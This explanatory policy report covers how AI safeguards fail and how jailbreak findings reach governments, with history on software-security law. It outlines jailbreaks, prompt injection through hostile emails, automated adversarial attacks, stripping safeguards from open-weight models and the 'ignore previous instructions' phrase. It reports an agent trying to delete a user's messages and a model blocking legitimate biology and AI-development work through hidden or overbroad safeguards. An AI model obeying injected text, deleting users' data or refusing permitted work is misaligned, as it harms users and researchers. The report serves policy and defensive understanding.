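# AI regulation prompted by security failures, and how vulnerability reports reach policymakers

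## AI safeguards, how they fail, and how a failure reaches a government

Companies that offer AI systems to the public build in safeguards meant to stop the systems from giving harmful help, for instance with a weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers, companies and government testers regularly find ways past them. Many of these findings go no further than the developer. Some reach officials or legislators, who cite them as reasons for an order, a bill or a law. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after officials heard that outside researchers had got past its safeguards. The US had never used such powers on an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

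People who write AI rules tend to borrow from the decades of practice that governments and software companies have with security flaws. Someone finds a flaw, the maker patches it, and the law pressures makers who are slow to do so. Much of this approach applies to AI, but patching does not transfer well, which affects what a law can sensibly require.

### The safeguards on a deployed model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from an enormous body of text, some of it dangerous. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that current models can already produce phishing emails or malware, because the work closely resembles legitimate writing and programming. Unless the provider adds safeguards, the model will attempt these tasks when asked.

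Refusal training is the most basic safeguard developers add to a model. Developers give the model examples of requests to decline and reward it for declining. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, and the training only makes the model less likely to output it.

Developers protect the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they rate as dangerous. Running a large classifier on everything takes a lot of computing power, so developers look for ways to use less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a classifier that needs little computing power screens all traffic and sends only the suspicious part, about a tenth in one version, to a more accurate one.

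Access limits determine who may use which model. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Monitoring mostly works after the fact. Staff and automated tools look for patterns of misuse across many conversations and close the accounts behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that some misuse is hard to spot this way and that the closures sometimes affect people doing useful safety research.

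Each of these measures fails some of the time, so developers stack them, which they call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with slices of Swiss cheese: every slice has holes, and harm follows only where the holes line up. Stacking works best when the measures have different weaknesses, but sometimes they share one. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past both the classifier that checked requests and the one that checked answers by disguising a request and its answer together. A single classifier that checked each answer alongside its request roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but used about 50% more computation.

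### How safeguards fail

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should have blocked. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of them with one technique. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak in every system it attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the effort varied widely. One model took an expert ten minutes with a technique that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new technique. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend hardest, and the testers often found other kinds of request much easier to unblock. More capable models did not reliably resist attack better. In data from a public attack competition, capability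 accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker turns an AI system against its user by hiding instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or an email. In Rescorla's example, an AI assistant summarises a malicious email, which makes it leak the user's other emails. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares the assistant to a "confusable deputy", a helper with authority that an outsider can trick it into misusing. Many engineers first compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers learned to stop that attack by keeping commands and data apart. A language model takes in both as one stream of text, which is why the NCSC warned that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be,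 as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. Using developers' own figures, Bengio and colleagues put the attacker's success rate at about half, given ten tries.

An attacker can remove the safeguards from a model that can be downloaded. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so that anyone can run a copy. Whoever has a copy can leave out the company's classifiers and cheaply retrain the model to stop refusing. Rescorla notes that uncensored versions of popular open-weight models are already widely available and lose little of their ability. Hosting sites can delete copies, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the ones already on private machines. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

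A system can also fail without an attacker, by acting outside its test environment. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Developers test them inside a sandbox, a closed-off space that limits what an agent can access. The sandbox fails when the agent reaches something the testers meant to keep from it. Agents also misbehave in ordinary use. Rescorla mentions one that tried to delete all the messages of its user, a Meta employee who worked on AI safety. Developers can make the sandbox tighter, but an agent cut off from the outside world cannot do much of the work people want from it.

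### Why a jailbreak is not a bug

An ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. When a rule is wrong, an engineer can usually reproduce the failure at will, find the faulty lines, rewrite them and release a patch. The patch normally takes nothing away from honest users. Patches sometimes break things, and many people never install them, but the repair itself is a defined task that can be finished.

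Flaws in a language model cannot be traced to a faulty line of code. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) point out that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes the model, which makes its flaws harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit. Refusal training and classifiers both use examples to set the boundary between requests to answer and requests to block. No collection of examples covers everything people might type, so some harmful requests will always get through. CNAS treats this as a property of machine learning in general, not as a mistake by any one company.

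Jailbreaks also tend to work only some of the time, because the same chatbot can respond differently to the same prompt. A developer who receives a report may try the prompt once, get a refusal and conclude that nothing is wrong, while an attacker can keep trying. Reproducing a jailbreak therefore means measuring how often it works. A 50% chance of at least one success in ten tries, the figure for prompt injection, requires only about a 7% chance on each try if the tries are independent.

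Developers can still act on a jailbreak once they know about it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reject Google's argument that such problems take long-term effort to fix, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 report partly supports them. The company trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

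### The price of a stricter classifier

Suppose a model receives a million requests in a day, 100 of them harmful, and the developer can run its classifier at a loose or a strict setting.

| Invented figures | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked, out of 100 | 80 | 98 |
| Harmful requests that get through | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless requests blocked, out of 999,900 | about 500 | about 20,000 |

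The strict setting stops 18 more harmful requests than the loose one, but it also blocks about 19,500 more harmless ones, over a thousand for each extra harmful request stopped. Even at the loose setting, 500 of the 580 blocks are false positives, meaning harmless requests blocked by mistake. The loose classifier is very accurate, since it errs on only one harmless request in 2,000, but harmful requests are so rare that the false positives outnumber them.

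Repeated tries also raise an attacker's chance of getting through. If each try is independent, an attacker who makes ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once at the loose setting (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and an 18% chance at the strict one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real tries aren't independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which helps them, but they may lose their account after a run of blocked requests.

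A better classifier can refuse fewer legitimate requests while also being harder to jailbreak. An earlier Anthropic system refused 0.38% of real traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues reduced this to 0.05%. In 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions, although experts with automated tools had broken an intermediate version. The researchers work for Anthropic and were testing its own product, and this advantage over attackers may not have lasted long. The paper appeared in January 2026, and CNAS reports that UK AISI developed a stronger method of attack in February.

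Developing a better classifier takes weeks or months of research, but a developer can make an existing one stricter almost at once. A company under pressure to act quickly, from a government or from its own launch date, will tend to do the latter. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin than any earlier model. Its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a weaker model, including requests for help with lab results or a biology course. About two months later, a rewritten classifier cut these diversions by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions also fell from 93% to 56% when refusals were counted as failures, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

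### From a finding to a government

News of a failure can reach officials in several ways:

- The finder reports it to the developer, which may pass it on. The NCSC and UK AISI have both backed company programmes that pay for such reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.
- The finder reports it to a coordinating body, which alerts every company affected. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for software since 1988.
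- Government testers find it themselves, at UK AISI or at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- A researcher breaks a model's safeguards live, in front of lawmakers or their staff.
- A journalist reports it, and officials read the story along with everyone else.
- A public auditor examines the safeguards and reports to the legislature, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does for the US Congress.
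- The company discloses an incident of its own, because a law requires it or because it promised to.

The route affects what the official learns. A live demonstration proves that a jailbreak exists, but not how often it works or what its capability gain is, meaning what it lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools, such as search engines, already allow. A report that comes through the developer can include these details, but the developer is assessing its own failure, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have reason to understate its severity. Government testers have no product to protect, but outsiders may never see their work. UK AISI spent two years sharing its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

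In mid-2026, companies began drafting severity scales to try to give everyone the same information. CNAS also wants a standing process in which CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive each report, reproduce the attack and test it on other companies' models before anyone decided how to respond.

### Judging the rule that follows

The text of an order, the opening findings of a bill or a sponsor's statement will usually show whether officials cited a finding as a reason for a rule. The finding caused the rule only if the government would have acted differently, or later, without it, and a citation alone doesn't show this. Officials often have a draft ready and cite a fresh incident because it persuades people. Conversely, a confidential test result may change a minister's mind and never appear in any document.

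Whether a measure addresses a failure depends on the kind of failure. An order to patch can address a software bug, but an order to make a model impossible to jailbreak requires something that nobody knows how to build. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing for Congress rather than an audit, states that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse. Companies can carry out a duty to test, watch for attacks and respond quickly, but a duty on companies that host their models does not cover downloadable models. Rescorla concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical and that policy should concentrate on the harm downstream. The AI Security Institute is more hopeful about safeguards on the most capable models, which it expects to delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give defenders time to prepare. The two views are compatible, and together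 they suggest judging a safeguard rule by how long it delays misuse and what people do with that time.

A rule can miss the failure that prompted it, leaving the public exposed while officials believe they have dealt with the problem. It can also burden defenders and researchers more than attackers, a constant risk when the rule covers dual-use abilities, such as finding software flaws, that are useful for both defence and attack. Anthropic lists penetration testing and red teaming, in which professionals attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, among the activities that Fable 5 should block until the company has better ways to confirm who is asking. A criminal refused by Fable 5 can switch to an open-weight model, but an employer's rules or a client's contract may forbid a professional from doing the same.

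People may not know that a safeguard is restricting their work. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 was released with hidden safeguards on work to develop advanced AI models, and that Anthropic apologised and made them visible after researchers complained. Some rules would hinder developers without stopping criminals. For instance, a ban on sharing jailbreaks would probably leave criminals trading them in private, while developers, who need them to make repairs, would hear of fewer.

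## Rules made after software security findings, 1998 to 2022

Governments had to decide how to respond to security findings long before chatbots existed. Sometimes they made the manufacturer repair the flaw. At other times they restricted the tools and methods used to find flaws, which mostly affected the finders, or required that each flaw be reported to the state early. In a case that went better than most, US regulators got a flaw repaired in 2015 after two researchers took over a moving Jeep.

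### The Jeep recall

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used their laptops to take control of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter for Wired magazine drove it. They got in through the car's Uconnect entertainment system, which was connected to Sprint's mobile network, and could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition. The system had a communications port, left open by mistake, that accepted commands without checking who sent them.

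Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, had known about the open port for 18 months. An outside firm found the weakness in a penetration test in January 2014, according to a chronology that the company's American arm, FCA US (2015), gave to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). New cars began to get a fix that July, but owners of older ones had to wait another year. Miller and Valasek alerted the company in October 2014, Autoblog (2015) reported. US law gives a carmaker five days to tell NHTSA about a safety defect, but Fiat Chrysler did not consider the flaw a defect. It informed the agency only after the two researchers announced they would present their work at a conference, according to Claims Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Didn’t Notify Regulators About Hack Risk for 18 Months* (2015).

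Fiat Chrysler briefed NHTSA on 15 July and released a software update the next day. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015) records that the agency received the researchers' report on 20 July. Wired published its story on 21 July, and NHTSA asked for a formal recall the same day. By 23 July, Sprint had blocked the port across its network and Fiat Chrysler had recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Claims Journal called it the first recall prompted by cybersecurity concerns.

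Sprint's block protected every car from long-range attack without any action by owners. The software update took longer because owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer. About 38% of the recalled vehicles had the remedy by October 2015 and 98.6% by July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). The agency also checked whether the repair worked. It investigated 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them filed after the Wired story, and confirmed none. It closed the inquiry in January 2016 after finding that the remedies "appear to have eliminated" the flaws that allowed remote control, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016).

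Fiat Chrysler had decided to offer the update a week before the story appeared, so NHTSA did not prompt the fix. The agency added a recall, with quarterly progress reports and an inquiry into whether the repair worked. A recall suited the problem because the fault was so specific. Engineers could identify the open port, the company knew which vehicles had it, and a single network operator could shut it off. NHTSA already had the power to seek recalls, so no new law was needed.

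### The bills that followed the Jeep

On the day of the Wired story, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the SPY Car Act (U.S. Senate, *Security and Privacy in Your Car Act of 2015*, 2015), which would have required carmakers to separate critical systems from the rest, test them for weaknesses and equip cars to detect and stop attacks. The hack publicized the bill but did not prompt it. Markey had published a report the year before showing that only two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to an attack in real time, and the senators' announcement already included a supportive quote from Miller and Valasek. The bill, which died in committee, would have given regulators three years to write the final standards and carmakers another two to comply.

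A House committee's draft bill of October 2015 targeted the hackers instead. It proposed a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for anyone who accessed a car's control systems or driving data without authorisation, and the penalty could apply separately to each system, according to Quartz's *Congress is mulling whether to fine American car hackers $100,000*. The bill made no exception for research. In the Federal Trade Commission's testimony to the committee, *Examining Ways to Improve Vehicle and Roadway Safety* (2015), Maneesha Mithal warned that the ban would discourage people from finding security flaws and reporting them to manufacturers, and cited Miller and Valasek's paper as an example.

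The same draft would have protected carmakers from the Commission's enforcement if they followed best practices written by a council on which carmakers held at least half the seats. This was a poor response to a case in which a company had left a port open and taken 18 months to tell its regulator, because the draft would have reduced the legal risk for companies and raised it for the people who exposed them.

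Neither bill became law, and NHTSA continued to use its existing powers. In its final enforcement guidance, NHTSA (2016) postponed detailed advice on cybersecurity but insisted that it had authority over the subject. It also considered a software hazard to be a defect once engineers know its cause, even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road. That view would have made it harder for Fiat Chrysler to argue that an open port that had harmed no one was not a defect.

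### How a rule on spyware caught researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 41 countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each country requires export licences for those goods under its own law. During the Arab Spring, it emerged that repressive governments had used Western surveillance software to spy on dissidents. In response, Britain and France negotiated the addition of "intrusion software" to the lists in 2013 (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

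To count as intrusion software, a program had to meet two conditions:

1. Someone had designed or modified it specially to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", the features that stop a computer from running code it shouldn't.
2. It either extracted or changed data, or diverted another program from its normal path so that it would carry out instructions from outside.

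The negotiators controlled products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself, meaning programs that met both conditions. The apparent aim was to let researchers exchange samples of malicious code freely while regulating the companies that sell the means to produce and run it, according to Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of “Intrusion Software” and “Controlled Items”*.

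This definition causes a problem because researchers write similar code. When they find a flaw, they often write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it, to prove to the manufacturer that the flaw is dangerous. The definition treats that exploit much as it treats spyware.

| Step in the definition | Spyware sold to a police force | A researcher's exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it evade monitoring or defeat protections? | Yes, it hides from antivirus software | Often, because an exploit that the usual protections stop proves little |
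| Does it take or change data, or divert a program? | Yes, it copies messages | Yes, it makes the program run the researcher's code |
| Is the code itself controlled? | No | No |
| What is controlled? | The console that officers use to run it | Tools that generate exploits, and the know-how for developing them |

The last row caused difficulty for researchers. Modern software contains more bugs than anyone can fix, so some research groups build tools that generate exploits automatically to show developers which bugs matter most. Bratus and colleagues pointed out that the control applied directly to such tools. It could also apply to a researcher who explained to a foreign manufacturer how an exploit worked, since an explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software.

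Some purely defensive products met the definition too. Engineers have to patch certain critical servers while they are running. Operating systems shuffle the location of components in memory to make attacks harder, so the patching tool has to find the component and redirect it to the corrected code. Under a literal reading of the definition, the tool defeats a protective countermeasure and diverts a program from its path. The definition exempted debuggers, which programmers use to examine software as it runs, and a few other kinds of product. But Bratus and colleagues argued that the exemptions covered finished products while the definition covered basic operations. A component that performs a debugger's main function might not count as a debugger if released separately.

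Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials who had helped draft the control suggested they had never meant to catch legitimate research. But exporters have to comply with the text as written. RCE Security, a researcher's blog, described a student who felt unable to publish his full dissertation because he couldn't tell what the control covered.

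### The American draft of 2015 and the long repair

The US Commerce Department made the problem worse when it proposed its own version in May 2015. The draft, published in the Federal Register as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions other than for work on behalf of the US government. It expressly covered penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Officials would by default have denied a licence for anything with zero-day capabilities, meaning the ability to exploit flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about, which are the ones researchers most need to report.

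US export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so a security team in California could have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office.

The department admitted in the draft that it did not know what impact the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research. It received 264 comments. Google warned that the proposal could hurt vulnerability research (Vijayan, 2015, *Proposed Export Controls Will Hamper Security Research, Google Argues*). The company also argued that redrafting the American rule would not be enough because the international text was itself flawed. Security firms such as Symantec and FireEye made similar objections, as did human rights groups, which had originally wanted controls on spyware.

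The department withdrew the draft, and in 2016 it tried to have the intrusion software control removed. The other members refused, but in December 2017 they agreed to narrower wording, after the American delegation had brought in technical experts, including the vulnerability disclosure specialist Katie Moussouris. The new text covered software designed for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that communicated with it, and left out updates that a system's owner had authorised. It also exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. Hinck noted that the broad definition of intrusion software remained, so a legitimate tool used for neither disclosure nor incident response could still be covered.

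Commerce issued a new rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. The rule included a licence exception that allows exports to most destinations, but the law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow set of transactions. The department made further changes in a final rule in May 2022.

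There is little evidence that the control did much to limit spyware in its early years. It took effect in the EU in 2015, but European companies kept selling surveillance kits to Middle Eastern governments, according to Hinck. An export control only requires a licence, which a government can grant if it favours the buyer. Researchers, meanwhile, faced legal uncertainty from the start. People who write exploits would probably have exposed the problem within weeks if they had been asked to comment before the 2013 agreement.

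### Anti-hacking and copyright law

EFF, a digital rights group, objected to the House car bill partly because two vague laws were already discouraging American researchers from studying vehicles.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" and also lets private parties sue. Congress never defined authorization. For years, some prosecutors and courts treated a breach of a website's terms of service or an employer's policy as enough, which left the legality of much ordinary security testing in doubt. In 2008, Massachusetts's transit authority sued three MIT students under the CFAA because they planned to present flaws in its fare cards at DEF CON, a hacker conference. A federal judge blocked the talk, and another judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended. Attendees already had the slides, so the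 order did not keep the flaws secret.

The other law was section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of films and music, but software is copyrighted too, so the ban also covers locks on the code in a car or a pacemaker, even when a researcher pirates nothing. The Act has an exception for security testing, but it requires the permission of the computer's owner and has other conditions that made researchers reluctant to rely on it.

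In 2001, the recording industry warned Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, that he could face legal action under the DMCA if he published his team's work on defeating its music watermarks. The team withdrew its paper from a conference in April and went to court. The industry then said it had never meant to sue, and the researchers presented the paper in August.

Courts rarely convicted anyone for good-faith research, but case counts understate the effect of these laws because a threatening letter can be enough to stop a researcher who has no lawyer. A working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, surveyed researchers in 2016, and 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. They were reporting what they might do, and researchers with bad experiences may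 have been more willing to answer.

Protection came piecemeal, through temporary exemptions from section 1201 that the Librarian of Congress can grant every three years. In October 2015, a week after the House hearing on fining car hackers, the Librarian exempted good-faith research on cars, consumer devices and some medical devices, though most of the exemption didn't take effect for a year. The 2018 exemption dropped the list of devices. The 2021 version removed a condition under which researchers lost the exemption if they broke any other law. The exemption still covers only getting past a lock, not distributing tools for doing so, and its supporters have to seek renewal each time it expires. Researchers who test AI systems later sought their own exemption.

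The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a licence plate database in exchange for money. The Court held that he had not broken the Act because he was allowed to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. The decision weakened the theory that breaking a rule about how to use a computer amounts to hacking it, but left open some questions about terms of service.

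In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy took most of its definition of such research from the copyright exemption. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

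The policy is an improvement for researchers, but it is not a full safe harbor. States can still prosecute under their own hacking laws, companies can still sue, and a later Attorney General can withdraw the policy without asking Congress. It is also written for researchers looking for security flaws, so it fits poorly with testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice.

### China's 48-hour rule

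In 2021, while the US was easing the pressure on researchers, China began requiring companies to report flaws in their products to the government. Three Chinese agencies issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July, and they took effect in September. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Researchers who don't make the product are encouraged, but not required, to report to the platform.

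Under the rule, researchers also generally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has a patch, and they may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual other than the manufacturer. The stated purpose is to get flaws reported and repaired in an orderly way and to reduce security risks. Much of the text resembles coordinated disclosure, which also asks researchers to stay quiet until a patch is ready. Unusually, the state gets the details of a flaw while it can still be exploited, since few companies can write, test and distribute a patch in two days.

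A case from the first few months gave an idea of how officials wanted companies to behave. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a vast number of programs. The engineer followed ordinary disclosure practice and reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The two-day duty probably did not apply, since Alibaba had not made Log4j.

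Western analysts suspected that Chinese intelligence would use the reports for attacks. In 2017, researchers at Recorded Future, a security company, had found that China's national vulnerability database, which the Ministry of State Security runs, tended to delay publishing the more dangerous flaws. They inferred that the ministry, China's main civilian intelligence service, was first evaluating those flaws for its own operations.

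*Sleight of Hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces where reports go under China's new rule. It found that the industry ministry shares them with the national computer emergency team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security and a company that has worked for the military. Organisations that carry out or support hacking therefore have a route to the reports. Microsoft noted in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that attackers based in China were using more zero-day flaws, and judged that the increase likely reflected the rule's first full year.

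There is fairly strong evidence that intelligence services have access to the reports, but the evidence that they use them in attacks is weaker, because neither Microsoft nor Cary and Del Rosso matched a particular attack to a report filed under the rule. Chinese groups were already skilled at finding flaws, and defenders worldwide were getting better at noticing zero-day attacks, so some increase in observed attacks might have appeared without the rule. Still, intelligence services keep such use secret, and a company deciding whether to report a flaw can reasonably assume that a service with access to the report will use it.

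Other governments have a similar conflict of interest. US agencies sometimes keep secret the flaws they discover, and since 2017 the government has published its process for deciding which to disclose. In 2021, however, American companies had no general duty to report unpatched flaws in their products to the government. CNAS has proposed a standing process that would send jailbreak reports to the National Security Agency, which defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones.

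## Published jailbreaks and the first American AI rules, 2023 to 2025

When chatbots became popular, American officials had no equivalent of a product recall for them. From 2023 they tried letters, voluntary promises, an executive order and state bills, while researchers kept publishing jailbreaks. The dates and official texts mostly don't support the idea that the jailbreaks led to the rules. Officials knew that safeguards were weak, and sometimes wrote that assumption into a definition, but the orders, bills and laws do not cite a particular jailbreak as a reason.

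### The senators' letter about LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta offered a large language model called LLaMA to approved researchers. Within days, someone had posted the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risk of a leak and what it had done to prevent abuse (U.S. Senate, 2023).

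The senators' main evidence about safeguards was a comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money to get out of trouble, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. They also cited press reports of misuse and a Europol paper about ChatGPT. They did not say how many requests anyone had tried.

Users didn't need to jailbreak LLaMA because Meta had released it as a research model without the kind of refusal training that ChatGPT had. The senators who wrote to Meta about LLaMA were more worried that nobody could recall the model. They argued that a company can update a model it hosts when people abuse it, while a downloaded model stays available to criminals. They also acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and prevent a few companies from dominating the field. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA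 leak is a threat* still saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

The letter had no legal force. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, the successor to LLaMA, and let most businesses use it. The release included a chat version trained to refuse some requests, which addressed the missing safeguards, but the model was no easier to recall than the first.

### Promises from seven companies

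On 21 July 2023, three days after the Llama 2 release, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Hogan Lovells, *White House announces AI companies' voluntary commitments to address AI-related risks*). The companies promised to involve outside experts in testing their models for dangerous abilities, and to publish reports that included adversarial testing results. They also made two promises directly relevant to jailbreaks. They would work towards sharing information about "attempts to circumvent safeguards" with each other and with governments, and would offer bounties or prizes to people who reported weaknesses responsibly.

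The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited its commitments about particular models to those more powerful overall than the frontier models of the time, such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The promises of red teaming and bounties therefore did not cover the chatbots people were already using. The commitment to protect model weights covered only unreleased weights, so Meta could sign it and continue to publish its models.

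The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding rules. They set no deadline for reporting a jailbreak and no penalty for failing to report one.

### An automated jailbreak

Six days after the announcement, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that a computer could generate universal jailbreaks. Earlier jailbreaks had mostly depended on people inventing scenarios that confused a model. Inventing them took time, and the jailbreaks often stopped working. The researchers developed their attack on small open-weight models, whose internal workings they could inspect, and then tried it on commercial models they could use only as customers.

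They tested the commercial models on 388 harmful requests and counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| Model | Complied with the plain request | Complied with at least one version of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |

The right-hand column favors the attacker because it counts a request as a success if any one of several versions of the attack worked. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight answers per request. The best single version worked on GPT-4 for 34.5% of requests. Even so, an attack developed on free models had worked on other companies' products, so keeping a model's weights secret did not protect it. The researchers also broke the small chat version of Llama 2, which had refusal training. An attack developed on that model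 worked on 84% of 100 requests that had not been used to develop the attack.

The large difference between Claude 2 and the other models suggests that developers' choices mattered. It doesn't prove that Claude 2 was secure, since the researchers had more success attacking it when they added some manual work. They also didn't measure how much the answers increased a user's capabilities, since an answer that was wrong or already on the internet could still count as a success.

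Zou and colleagues followed the practice of coordinated disclosure by giving OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic their preliminary results before publishing. They did not expect a simple fix. Researchers had studied similar attacks on image-recognition systems for years, but developers almost never used the best defences because these took too much computing power, made the systems less accurate and usually stopped only a narrow range of attacks.

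The study was published too late to have prompted the White House commitments, though the companies may have known about the work when they signed them. It involved the same models that the White House had used to define the limit of the commitments' scope.

### Public red teaming at DEF CON

In May 2023 the White House announced a public test of chatbots at DEF CON, the hacker conference, that August. About 2,200 people spent two and a half days trying to make eight language models misbehave. The White House science office helped design the 21 challenges, which included getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, invent a law or excuse forced child labour. None of the challenges was about weapons.

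Contestants submitted a conversation for grading only when they thought they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702, or about 42%. That is a share of submissions, not of the more than 17,000 conversations held, so it does not measure how often the chatbots failed.

Success rates varied widely by task, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*. Graders accepted 76% of submissions that claimed to show bad arithmetic and 61% of those that claimed to show invented geography, but only 20% of those that claimed to show a model excusing human rights violations. More than half of submissions succeeded in the challenges to extract the credit card number or gain control of a fictitious company's network. The familiar trick of telling a chatbot to ignore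 its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts.

The organisers reported that the best strategies, such as asking for a story or speaking with authority on a subject, were hard to tell apart from ordinary use. A user who began with a false claim often got the chatbot to agree and elaborate. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the report, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming people's false beliefs.

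Regulators could not use the results to determine which company had the weakest safeguards. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) includes extracts in which the report acknowledges that the data did not identify the vendors and that the systems were not comparable, because some vendors supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied models with extra layers of protection.

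The US government endorsed red teaming before it had the results of the event. Later that August, Mislove (2023) wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, for the White House science office, that the event had shown how effective outside red teaming could be, but noted that the organisers were still analysing the data. They published their full report in April 2024, after President Biden had made red teaming part of an executive order.

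### Executive Order 14110

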